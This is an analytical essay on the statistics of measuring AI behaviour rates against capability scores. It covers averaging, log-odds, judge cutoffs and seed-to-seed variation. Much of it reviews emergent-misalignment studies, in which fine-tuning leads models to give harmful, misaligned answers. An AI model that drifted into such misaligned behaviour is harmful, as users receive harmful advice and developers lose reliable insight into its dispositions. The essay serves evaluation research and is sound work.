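In 1979, Seymour Epstein made the case for averaging: when he averaged people's behaviour over many occasions, the averages were very consistent. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, explains that people are a little more assertive than usual in some situations and a little less in others, and that these variations tend to cancel out. An average is therefore easier to predict than any one act.

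A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910 gives the size of the effect. It concerns reliability, the share of the variance in test scores that comes from real differences between the people tested and not from error. If a test has reliability ρ, a test K times as long, made of similar items, has reliability

ρ_K = Kρ/(1 + (K − 1)ρ).

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, apply the Spearman-Brown formula to AI benchmarks. A 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 would reach 0.89 with 100 items and 0.94 with 200. The formula also applies to behaviours. If single behaviours of one kind correlate 0.2 with each other, the middle of Mischel's range, an average of 10 has a reliability of 0.71 and an average of 50 has 0.93. Mischel's low correlations between single behaviours are therefore compatible with Epstein's high correlations between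 averages.

The Spearman-Brown formula follows from the averaging formula. The variance of an average is s²[r + (1 − r)/k], of which rs² is shared. Dividing the shared part by the total gives kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), which is the Spearman-Brown formula with r in place of ρ and k in place of K.

The two literatures use "consistent" in nearly opposite senses. For Epstein, it meant that differences between people persisted, so someone friendlier on average this month would also be friendlier next month. For AI developers, it means that runs differ little to begin with. An average can be consistent in both senses. With 50 skills and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the average has a reliability of 0.85, so it ranks the runs quite well, yet its spread across runs is only about a third of a single skill's. A benchmark's high reliability therefore doesn't show that training details hardly matter.

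Epstein's reply did not make single acts predictable either. According to W. W. Norton's chapter, the dispute is about more than statistics, because calling somebody friendly is usually a claim about how they act over the long run. That is useful to know about a future roommate, but a company releasing a model often needs to know about one specific behaviour, such as whether it will help somebody build a weapon. A steady average over other behaviours offers no reassurance about that one.

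### Behaviour rates are averages too

One objection is that a behaviour rate already averages over many responses, as Epstein recommended. If averaging steadies a benchmark score, it should steady a behaviour rate just as well.

It does steady the rate, but only against the luck of which responses the model happens to produce. Truong and Koyejo explain the point with generalizability theory, a method that Lee Cronbach and others developed in 1972 for splitting the error in a score by its source. When several raters score each model on several items, the error in comparing the models has a variance of

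σ²_pi/n_i + σ²_pr/n_r + σ²_e/(n_i × n_r),

where n_i is the number of items and n_r the number of raters. The term σ²_pi measures how far particular models do unexpectedly well or badly on particular items, σ²_pr does the same for particular raters, and σ²_e is what remains. Hiring more raters shrinks the last two terms and leaves the first as it was.

We can treat behaviours as items and repeated responses as raters. If a test covers one behaviour, n_i is 1, and σ²_pi stays at full size however many responses the researcher collects. This term reflects the part of a model's tendency that is specific to that behaviour, which would average out over many behaviours.

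Suppose 50 behaviours each occur in about 20% of responses, with a true standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. A researcher who can collect 1,000 responses per model could use them all to measure one behaviour or divide them among all 50, with 20 responses each.

| How the 1,000 responses are spent | Real spread between runs | Noise | Observed spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| One behaviour | 10.0 points | 1.3 | 10.1 |
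| 50 behaviours, correlation 0 | 1.4 points | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 50 behaviours, correlation 0.1 | 3.4 points | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 50 behaviours, correlation 0.5 | 7.1 points | 1.3 | 7.3 |

The noise is the same in every row because each row uses the same number of responses. With 10,000 responses to one behaviour, the noise would drop to 0.4 points, but the observed spread would still be 10 points.

The objection is partly right about tests with varied prompts. A sycophancy test might ask for opinions on poems, business plans and medical beliefs, and a model could flatter people more about their poems than about their medical beliefs. Such a test averages over contexts as a mathematics benchmark averages over algebra and geometry, so comparing these two is fairer than comparing the sycophancy test with a benchmark of 50 subjects. A test that repeats one prompt 1,000 times doesn't average over contexts,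 so the natural comparison is a single mathematics question asked 1,000 times.

Averaging over behaviours hides differences between models, just as averaging over skills does. Two models can have the same overall rate of misaligned behaviour but differ in which behaviours make up that rate.

### When many dispositions move together

The artifact hypothesis can explain away only the variation that is specific to individual behaviours. A change that shifts many behaviours in the same direction will show up in any average of them, no matter how many are averaged.

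Suppose a new reward adds 5 points to the rate of each of 50 unwanted behaviours, while random variation between seeds moves each rate independently with a standard deviation of 10 points. For any one behaviour, the effect is half a standard deviation, and a researcher comparing one model trained with the reward to one trained without it would probably miss it. Averaging all 50 rates makes the effect easier to find, because it is still 5 points but the standard deviation falls to 1.4, making the effect three and a half standard deviations.

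Emergent misalignment, if it is as broad as the name implies, would raise a score averaged over hundreds of harmful behaviours. Comparing an average with a single rate could not explain that rise. OpenAI's goblins, by contrast, are a single verbal habit, and even a 20-point rise in one habit would move an average over 200 habits by only a tenth of a point.

It makes sense to average skill scores because more correct answers are always better. Dispositions such as a readiness to refuse, a liking for jokes or a taste for risk mostly have no such natural direction, which also complicates averaging them. If retraining makes a model 10 points more likely to refuse harmless requests and 10 points less likely to comply with harmful ones, the average of the two rates doesn't change, although the model has become much more cautious. Scoring both as signs of caution would show a change of 10 points.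 The correlation between dispositions, and therefore how steady their average is, depends partly on which end of each scale the researcher counts as high.

The comparison also depends on how the correlation r differs between skills and dispositions. Suppose each skill and each disposition varies by 10 points between runs, but r is 0.1 among skills and 0.5 among dispositions scored in a common direction. Comparing one skill with one disposition would make them look equally sensitive and miss a real gap. Averages over 50 of each would vary by 3.4 points for skills and 7.1 for dispositions.

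## What thresholds, judges and low base rates do to a behaviour rate

Averaging makes scores for both skills and behaviours more stable. How researchers decide what counts as a behaviour, and how they express a change in its rate, can also make the same shift in a model look large or small.

### From responses to a rate

The standard procedure for measuring emergent misalignment comes from Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They asked the model open-ended questions, sampled many answers and had a judge model score each one from 0 to 100 for alignment and separately for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that gibberish isn't counted as misaligned. The misalignment rate is the share of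 coherent answers that are misaligned.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most later studies kept this procedure, typically with around fifty questions and sometimes with fewer than ten. Its benchmark has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, each with its own scoring guide.

Researchers also have to decide how to count refusals. Domingues and colleagues count a refusal as good behaviour when the prompt invites something dangerous, but exclude refusals when the prompt tests for something like sycophancy, because a refusal then gives the judge nothing to assess. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 prompts and gives harmful answers to 10 of the other 40. The harmful rate is 10% of all responses, or 25% of the answered ones. If retraining cuts refusals to 20 and a quarter of the answers are still harmful, the first rate doubles to 20% and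 the second stays at 25%.

### The same shift at different starting rates

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of responses, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A rate of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Adding 2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 7.4, whatever the starting rate.

A behaviour that occurs in 0.25% of responses has odds of 0.0025/0.9975, or log-odds of −5.99. Adding 2 to the log-odds gives −3.99, which corresponds to a rate of 1.8%. At higher starting rates, the same shift changes the rate by a very different amount.

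| Rate before | Rate after | Ratio | Difference | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 1.8% | 7.3 | 1.6 points | 2 |
| 50% | 88% | 1.8 | 38 points | 2 |
| 85% | 97.7% | 1.1 | 12.7 points | 2 |

Suppose the first row is a rare harmful behaviour and the last is a benchmark score. If researchers report the behaviour as a ratio and the benchmark in points, they will say that the behaviour became seven times as common while the benchmark rose by 13 points, and the disposition will seem to have changed far more. If they report both in points, the behaviour rose by less than 2 points, and the benchmark will seem to have changed more. The choice of measure can therefore exaggerate a change in disposition or hide it.

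Ratios also depend on which outcome the researcher counts. The benchmark's accuracy rose by a factor of 1.1, but its error rate fell from 15% to 2.3%, a factor of more than six. Counting errors instead of correct answers reverses the sign of a change in log-odds but not its size.

Two changes in GPT-4 between March and June 2023 show how the comparison depends on the scale. Its score on prime and composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and its rate of answering sensitive questions directly fell from 21% to 5%. The mathematics score fell twice as far in percentage points (33 against 16), but the behaviour rate fell by a larger factor (4.2 against 1.6). In log-odds, both fell by 1.6. Other differences remain large in log-odds. GPT-4's medical exam score changed by 0.3 and its willingness to answer opinion surveys by 5.0.

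The case for log-odds assumes that models follow the exam formula from item response theory, in which a given change in ability moves the log-odds equally on every item with the same slope. Models may not follow that formula.

Log-odds estimates are also noisy at low rates. The standard error from n independent responses is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)), so with 1,000 responses it is 0.06 at a rate of 50% and 0.63 at a rate of 0.25%. If the behaviour never appears in the sample, the estimate is minus infinity. For a model with a true rate of 0.25%, that would happen in about 61% of tests with 200 responses.

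The other drawback is that pooling prompts with different base rates understates the shift in log-odds. Suppose a model misbehaves 0.25% of the time on half the prompts and 50% of the time on the rest, and retraining adds 2 to the log-odds on every prompt. The overall rate rises from 25% to 45%, a shift of only 0.9 in log-odds. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions understates a change in skill in the same way. Researchers can avoid this by estimating the shift for each item and then combining the estimates.

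### The argument over emergent abilities

Researchers have already had a similar dispute about measuring capabilities. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that some of these jumps in ability came from the choice of metric.

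Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability q, and the answer is marked correct only if all L digits are right. If the digits are independent, the chance of a correct answer is q^L. For a five-digit answer, raising q from 50% to 70% to 90% raises the score from 3% to 17% to 59%. Equal gains in single-digit accuracy therefore produce a small rise in the score and then a much larger one. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that digits aren't independent and use the formula as an approximation.

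They tested the idea on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. When they scored the same answers by the number of edits needed to correct each one, instead of marking them right or wrong, the sudden gains became smooth. With more test questions, the small models, which had seemed to score zero, did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model's most probable option is the correct one.

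Schaeffer and colleagues produced an apparent jump in ability on purpose. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct images, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly with size. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

They did not claim that real jumps never happen. According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists pointed out that the work doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes jumps that still appear on several continuous measures.

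The same argument applies to dispositions because a misalignment rate also counts scores past a cutoff. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that if a test reports how often a continuous score passes a threshold, the reported number can change sharply while the score's distribution changes smoothly.

Suppose a judge's alignment scores for one model follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and answers scoring below 30 count as misaligned. If the mean score is 70, about 0.4% of answers are misaligned. The rate rises to 2.3% at a mean of 60, 9% at 50 and 25% at 40. The first ten-point drop makes misaligned answers six times as common, while the last makes them less than three times as common. A model that seems to have suddenly turned bad may have been getting slightly worse for some time.

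This doesn't settle whether dispositions are more sensitive to training details than capabilities are, since most benchmarks also mark each answer right or wrong. But developers mostly track harmful behaviours with rates close to zero, while useful benchmarks tend to produce scores well away from 0% and 100%. A cutoff therefore distorts the two kinds of score differently, even when the underlying shifts are the same.

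### Scoring the same answers again

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured how much a misalignment rate depends on the scoring alone. They rescored answers that models had already written, changing the judge, the way of reading its score, and whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned. They read the score either as the judge's most probable number or as the average of all the numbers it might have given, weighted by their probabilities.

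| Model's fine-tuning data | Judge and method | Rate if 30 doesn't count | Rate if 30 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal data | GPT-4o mini, single number | 26.87% | 42.00% |
| Legal data | GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 32.71% | 32.71% |
| Unpopular aesthetic tastes | GPT-4o mini, single number | 3.72% | 9.62% |
| Unpopular aesthetic tastes | GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| Unpopular aesthetic tastes | GPT-5 mini, single number | 8.02% | 12.87% |

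For the model with unpopular tastes, single-number scoring of the same answers gave rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, a shift of 1.3 in log-odds with no change to the model. By comparison, when the rare word "goblin" became 2.75 times as common in ChatGPT, its log-odds rose by about 1.0.

The boundary matters so much because judges often give round numbers. In the legal case, the gap between the two rules implies that the judge gave exactly 30 to about 15% of the answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that its judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so a rate with a cutoff at 30 mostly counted how often the judge wrote one particular number. The weighted average gives the same rate under both rules because it seldom falls exactly on 30, but it doesn't remove differences between judges.

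Gupta and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't compare absolute rates across studies that use different judges. A company could make the same mistake if it upgraded its judge between two releases and read the difference in rates as a change in the model. Scoring both models with the same judge and rules largely removes this error, unless the judge treats the two models' styles differently.

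### Misalignment after odd but harmless training

Gupta and colleagues also asked how much misalignment appears after training on harmless data. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small public model, on 5,000 conversations expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture, and another on 200 ordinary questions whose answers mentioned excrement, such as manure or stool samples. They asked each model eight standard questions 150 times.

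The first model gave 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones (5.88%), and the second gave 47 out of 1,039 (4.52%). An earlier study reported 4.01% after training on deliberately harmful code, so a rate of that size doesn't show that a model learned anything specific from the harmful content.

Gupta and colleagues' account of the experiment doesn't give the rate before fine-tuning, and the result's bearing on the asymmetry claim depends on that rate. Other work suggests it was close to zero. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on four public models before fine-tuning and found rates of 0.0% to 0.2%. Nadaf found no misaligned answers among 400 from a 14-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned. If Gupta and colleagues' model also started near zero, odd but harmless data shifted its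 behaviour, which supports the disposition premise.

However, part of the rise could come from a loss of skill. The first model gave incoherent answers to 282 of its 1,200 prompts, so fine-tuning had damaged its coherence as well as its values. A confused model may give harmful advice without being more inclined to do harm, and dropping the incoherent answers removes only the worst confusion. But fine-tuning doesn't always cause misalignment. Domingues and colleagues found almost none in control models trained on the same prompts as their misaligned models but with good answers.

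Small features of the training data can also mislead researchers about what caused a change. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost immediately. The researchers traced most of this effect to differences in the length of the training responses. After they evened out the lengths, they could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. The models were sensitive to response length, a training detail the researchers had not meant to vary.

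### Moving the cutoff

If a cutoff creates an apparent change, moving the cutoff should make the change shrink or disappear. Bakman and colleagues tested this. They fine-tuned four models on advice that was sensible in its own setting, such as keeping research data so that others can reproduce a result, and then asked about settings where similar advice would be wrong, such as handling an app's user data. A judge scored each answer for misalignment from 0 to 100, and answers scoring 70 or above counted as misaligned. The rate of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality was 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning and 29.2–51.1% afterwards.

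Moving the cutoff between 50 and 90 changed the rates but not the before-and-after pattern, across three subjects and four models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result for a treatment that reduces misalignment. The researchers applied five cutoffs, from 20 to 40, to 509,453 scored answers, and nearly all of the 75 treated models showed a reduction at every cutoff. The treatment had less effect on the most severe answers, those scoring below 20, so the size of the benefit depended on the cutoff.

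These checks are good evidence that the direction of a change is real, but the asymmetry claim is about size, which still depends on the choice of scale. In Qwen3-4B, one of Bakman and colleagues' models, misaligned answers rose from 1.0% to 11.9% on privacy and from 6.9% to 18.3% on physical safety. Both rose by about 11 points, but in log-odds the privacy shift is 2.6 and the safety shift is 1.1.

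### Measuring without a cutoff

Researchers can also avoid the judge and the cutoff by measuring the probability a model assigns to a given answer. Haseeb and Tahir used this method alongside the usual rate in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026). They fine-tuned one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

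For the rate, they sampled eight answers to each of 168 prompts outside the training subjects and had a judge score them. For the continuous measure, they used fixed pairs of answers, one aligned and one misaligned, to separate sets of 50 and 10 prompts. They took the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the model assigned to the misaligned answer and subtracted the same average for the aligned answer. The preference shift is how much this difference grew from the original model to the fine-tuned one.

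| Measure | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, 168 prompts | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |
| Preference shift, 50 answer pairs | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 |
| Preference shift, 10 answer pairs | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.290 |

The preference for misaligned answers rose in all three models, so the cutoff did not create the change. The financial model ranks first on every measure, but its lead is much smaller on preference shift, the continuous measure. Its misalignment rate is 29% higher than the medical model's, while its preference shift is only 5% higher on the 50 pairs and 2% higher on the 10 pairs.

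This might mean that the cutoff exaggerates differences between the models, but we can't tell from this comparison because the two measures used different prompts. The choice of prompts alone has a large effect. On another set of nine prompts, the same three models gave misaligned answers 38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7% of the time. The medical model also wrote every answer in the pairs, so the pairs may suit its style and inflate its score.

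A continuous measure can also rank models differently from the judge. Nadaf fine-tuned models on insecure code and on the same code presented as teaching material for a security course. The educational version usually causes much less misalignment. His continuous measure compared the log-probabilities of whole misaligned and aligned answers to unrelated questions. By the end of training it had risen by an average of 39.5 for the insecure code and 35.0 for the educational version, but the judge rated 2% to 5% of answers misaligned for the insecure code and 6% to 8% for the educational version. The judged rates had wide error margins, and the experiment covered a single model family.

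Such a measure compares how likely the model is to write two particular texts, each of which it is extremely unlikely to write word for word. This isn't the log-odds of misbehaving. If it were, a rise of 39.5 would turn a model that almost never misbehaves into one that always does, but the actual rate stayed below 6%. The measure is useful for detecting a shift that a rate would miss, but it can't be compared directly with a benchmark score because the two use different units.

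### How much of a change scoring can explain

In Gupta and colleagues' test, scoring choices alone moved a rate by 1.3 in log-odds, so they could explain a difference of that size between two studies with different judges. Scoring choices can also make a modest shift in a rare behaviour look enormous, make a gradual change look sudden, and reverse the order of models with similar rates.

Thresholds, judges and low base rates can't easily explain large changes that researchers measure with the same judge, prompts and cutoff before and after training. On the gender-equality questions, Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 0.6% to 34.4%, a shift of 4.5 in log-odds. Scoring could account for that only if the judge misread the fine-tuned model's answers far more often than the original's, and did so at every cutoff. This is possible, because fine-tuning can change the length and tone of answers as well as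 their content. People would have to read a sample of the answers to rule it out.

Small tests can also miss a change. If a behaviour's rate rises from one in 100,000 responses to one in 10,000, its log-odds increase by 2.3, but a test of 1,000 responses would probably find no cases before or after the rise.

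## How much specific skills vary between training runs

The claim that small changes in training barely move capability scores rests mostly on broad benchmarks. But a behaviour rate is more naturally compared with the score on a single skill. When researchers train the same model many times and test one skill at a time, some skills vary little between runs and others depend heavily on the random seed.

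### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. All the runs started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same training examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT that gives the answer.

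The 100 models behaved very similarly on ordinary test questions. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average.

McCoy and colleagues used a second test, HANS, which checks whether a model understands sentence structure. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that answers yes whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first will get this pair wrong. On such swapped pairs, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Measurement noise can't explain a spread that wide, since even a test of only 100 pairs would add about 4 points.

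The models that did better on misleading pairs were mostly telling more of the pairs apart, not just answering "no" more often. Answering "no" more often would raise accuracy on misleading pairs but lower it on pairs where the words overlap and the second sentence does follow. All 100 models scored between 93% and 98% on the latter, while their scores on misleading pairs of every kind ranged from 5% to 55%. A greater tendency to answer "no" could therefore have lowered accuracy by at most five points on the pairs that follow, compared with a gain of up to 50 points on the misleading ones.

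Most of the grammatical skills in HANS varied much less, with a standard deviation of 5 points or less in more than two-thirds of its 30 subcategories. In many of these, though, nearly every model scored close to 0% or close to 100%. For example, no run got more than 4% of the misleading passive sentences right. At these extremes, differences in log-odds can appear as only small differences in percentage points, so the percentage scale may account for some of the low variation.

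Averaging did not hide the variation here. Scores on four of the five kinds of misleading word-overlap pair had standard deviations of 14 to 18 points, and the average over all five had a standard deviation of 12. If the five had varied independently, the average would have had a standard deviation of about 6, so the figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.8 between them. Scores on the main test stayed steady because a model can do well on it by using the word-overlap shortcut. Correcting for averaging cannot recover variation in a skill that a benchmark hardly tests.

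### Separate regions of the loss surface

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the weights of the same 100 models. They took two trained models A and B and blended their weights in varying proportions:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α between 0 and 1.

They then measured the loss of each blend on the ordinary test questions. If the loss stays low all the way from B to A, the two models lie in the same low region, or basin, of the loss surface. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them.

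The loss rose little between two models that had both learned to use sentence structure, or between two that had both learned the shortcut, but it rose more between models of different kinds. Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases or to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

Longer training would probably not have fixed the models that generalised poorly. In the paraphrase task, runs near the border between two clusters sometimes drifted into the larger one, which generalised better, but runs well inside either cluster became more entrenched in it as training went on. Chance differences early in fine-tuning could therefore determine which strategy a run ended with.

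In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and measured how much accuracy the hybrid lost. When they joined a good model to a poor one, the hybrid lost almost no accuracy if the join came early, but a good deal if it came more than three-quarters of the way through the network. The models shared most of their processing and differed in what they did with it in the final layers.

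Brown and colleagues also point out that even the good models got at most about 50% of the misleading pairs right. BERT had partly learned the skill in its best runs and had not learned it in its worst.

### Hundreds of seeds on arithmetic

McCoy and colleagues studied one model at one size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked how the spread between seeds changes as models grow. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on either addition or counting. The addition models trained on sums with up to 35 digits and were tested on sums with 40. The counting models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60. For each model size, they trained 200 addition models and 250 counting models, each with its own seed.

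The models learned the training task, but whether they could solve the longer test problems varied greatly. At many model sizes, the scores fell into two groups, one low and one high, with few in between. The smallest models all failed. Beyond a certain size, some runs succeeded, and the share of successes grew gradually as the models got larger.

This gives another explanation for the sudden jumps that Wei and colleagues called emergent. A researcher who trains only one model per size may see one model fail and the next size up succeed, which looks like a jump even though only the odds of success have changed. Zhao and colleagues got smooth curves with some random seeds and sudden jumps with others, on the same task and data.

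In the counting task, wider networks did worse on average over a range of sizes. Fewer runs succeeded as width increased, though the successful ones performed better.

Zhao and colleagues marked a 40-digit sum right only if every digit was correct. Schaeffer and colleagues had blamed harsh metrics of this kind for apparent jumps, so Zhao and colleagues also recorded the highest loss on any single token of each correct answer, which changes smoothly as a model improves. These losses still formed two groups, so the marking rule did not cause the split.

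### Eighty copies of a language model

Training a language model from scratch hundreds of times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a public model with half a billion weights, and randomized the weights in its last attention layer and output layer. They made 80 copies this way, each with a different random seed, and continued training each one on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

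When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to 0%. At 10%, the copies split into one group near 0% and another at or above 25%. At shares above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better.

The two groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer with one of the options, which the higher group had and the lower group hadn't. Knowledge was not the main difference, because a model that guesses on a four-option test gets 25%. The result is therefore less dramatic than if only some of the models had known history. An evaluator could also class answering in the required format as a behaviour. GPT-4's habit of wrapping code in formatting marks similarly looked like a lost skill until Chen and colleagues cleaned up the output.

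The split appeared in a continuous measure here too. For the 10% mixture, Zhao and colleagues computed the loss on the correct answers and applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. The departure was significant (p < 0.001). In some other mixtures, loss separated groups of models that accuracy did not, because several kinds of poor model had about the same accuracy.

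By contrast, the training losses of the 80 copies formed one smooth, nearly symmetrical peak. A developer who looked only at that broad measure would have concluded that the seed made little difference. The artifact hypothesis predicts this pattern.

### Larger models

The best evidence on full pretraining at a larger scale comes from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024). They trained ten models of 7 billion weights from scratch on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed for the starting weights. On HellaSwag, a test of about 10,000 questions on completing everyday descriptions, the standard deviation between models was 0.12 points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it was 1.75 points, with an average score of only 11.9%.

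In log-odds, the score on HumanEval, a programming test, varied nearly 30 times as much as the HellaSwag score. But measurement noise could account for all of the HumanEval variation, because on a test that short it could reach 2.5 points, more than the observed spread. As with van der Wal and colleagues' fifty small models, we can't tell how much programming skill really differed without correcting for noise item by item.

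The ten models also scored 25.9% on MMLU, about what guessing gets. When the researchers had each model choose among the answer texts instead of the letters A to D, the average rose to 37.5%. So these models had some of the knowledge but had not yet learned the lettered format, the same narrow skill that the copies of Qwen differed on. A 13-billion-weight model that Madaan and colleagues trained for longer learned it suddenly, at around 800 billion tokens. The ten reruns stopped well short of that, so they can't show whether the seed affects when a model learns the format.

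Smaller sets of reruns also show broad averages varying less than individual tests. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-weight model's training three times on different data. The average over ten benchmarks was 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6%, while one commonsense test ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight model with three seeds. Its average over downstream tasks varied by 0.5 points, while its score on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, varied by 1.6 points.

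Fine-tuned skills can vary more. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five seeds on a set of standard tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.3 points on one task and 4.3 on another (variances of 0.07 and 18.22). The paper suggests that the tasks with less variation had larger datasets or were simpler to learn.

### Reinforcement learning

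Roon blamed reinforcement learning for personality shifts between training runs. If he is right, skills trained with reinforcement learning might shift too.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models to write code, with three seeds for each setting. The share of problems solved on the first attempt had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points for models with 32 billion weights and 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion. How the programs failed varied more between seeds. In one setting with the larger models, the rate of failures from using too much time or memory averaged 17.3% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, compared with 0.5 points for the share of problems solved. This difference in spread remains when both rates are converted to log-odds to account for their different levels.

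*SD-Search* (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight model to answer questions by searching, and the model's average score varied by 0.8 points over five seeds. The paper found more variation on small test sets and notes that reinforcement learning generally varies more between seeds than ordinary fine-tuning does. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model to use tools on questions about images. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of one version's accuracy was 1.08 points for the pooled results and 3.36 points on a test of scientific charts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises against claiming a two-point gain in accuracy from a single seed because differences of that size are mostly variation between seeds.

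These results are for random changes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tested deliberate ones, using more than 400,000 hours of computing to compare training recipes. Several details, such as how the developer normalises the rewards or orders the problems, mainly changed how fast a model improved and hardly changed the level it finally reached. This is good evidence for the premise that capabilities are less sensitive to training details. However, some recipes did end at different levels, and if a developer stops training before the improvement levels off, recipes that differ only in speed will produce models that differ in skill.

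### A case that runs the other way

The most recent model in this group varied the most. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6 to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the random seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 overall on a test of mathematics, commonsense and logic, a wider gap than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the recipe. Yet all three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words.

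Kirouane and Petrocheilos call this an asymmetry, with accuracy unstable and behaviour fixed, which is the reverse of the one Hebbar and Hubinger suspected. Three runs are very few, as they acknowledge, and their confidence interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Scores for the language of reasoning were also at their ceiling, where they can't vary much. Another behaviour varied widely, with 10%, 41% and 3% of answers leaving out the requested final line.

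Nearly all of the fall in the second run came from logic, where the three scores were 56.2, 35.6 and 54.0. Mathematics and commonsense, the two stronger skills, barely moved. Together they averaged 86.2, 85.3 and 87.6, if the overall score is the plain average of the three parts.

In the logic test, a model labels each statement true, false or unknown. In one comparison, changing the seed cut the share of true statements labelled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model labelled them unknown instead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think the model's default answer changed, not its capability. They may be right, but they made this distinction after seeing the result, and the same reasoning could reclassify almost any unstable skill as a disposition.

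| Study | Runs | Steadier score (standard deviation in points) | Less steady score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | Ten, pretraining, 7 billion weights | HellaSwag, 0.12 | COPA, a 100-question test of cause and effect, 2.04 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Three per setting, reinforcement learning, 32 billion | Problems solved, 0.2–0.5 | Failures from time or memory limits, 1.3 (one setting) |
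| *PRIOR* | Three, reinforcement learning, 7 billion | All tests pooled, 1.08 | Scientific charts, 3.36 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Three, fine-tuning, 36 billion | Overall score, 4.4 | Logic, 11.3 |

Only the raw spread in scores is available for these models. The less stable scores often come from shorter or harder tests, so measurement noise explains part of the pattern.

### Skills at the edge of being learned

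A defender of the asymmetry claim can object that all the cases of large variation between runs involve skills the models could only just learn. BERT had barely begun to use sentence structure, the small transformers were near the smallest size that could add long numbers, and the logic test was the hardest part of the Greek benchmark for every model. A skill a model has thoroughly learned might not vary at all.

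The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose a share q of training runs learn a skill and score h on it, and the rest score l. The standard deviation between runs is

(h − l)√(q(1 − q)).

If runs that learn a skill score 80 points higher than runs that don't, and half the runs learn it, the standard deviation across runs is 40 points. It falls to about 8 points if 99% of runs learn the skill, and to about 2.5 if 99.9% do. This variation is largest when about half the runs learn the skill, and very small when almost all or almost none do.

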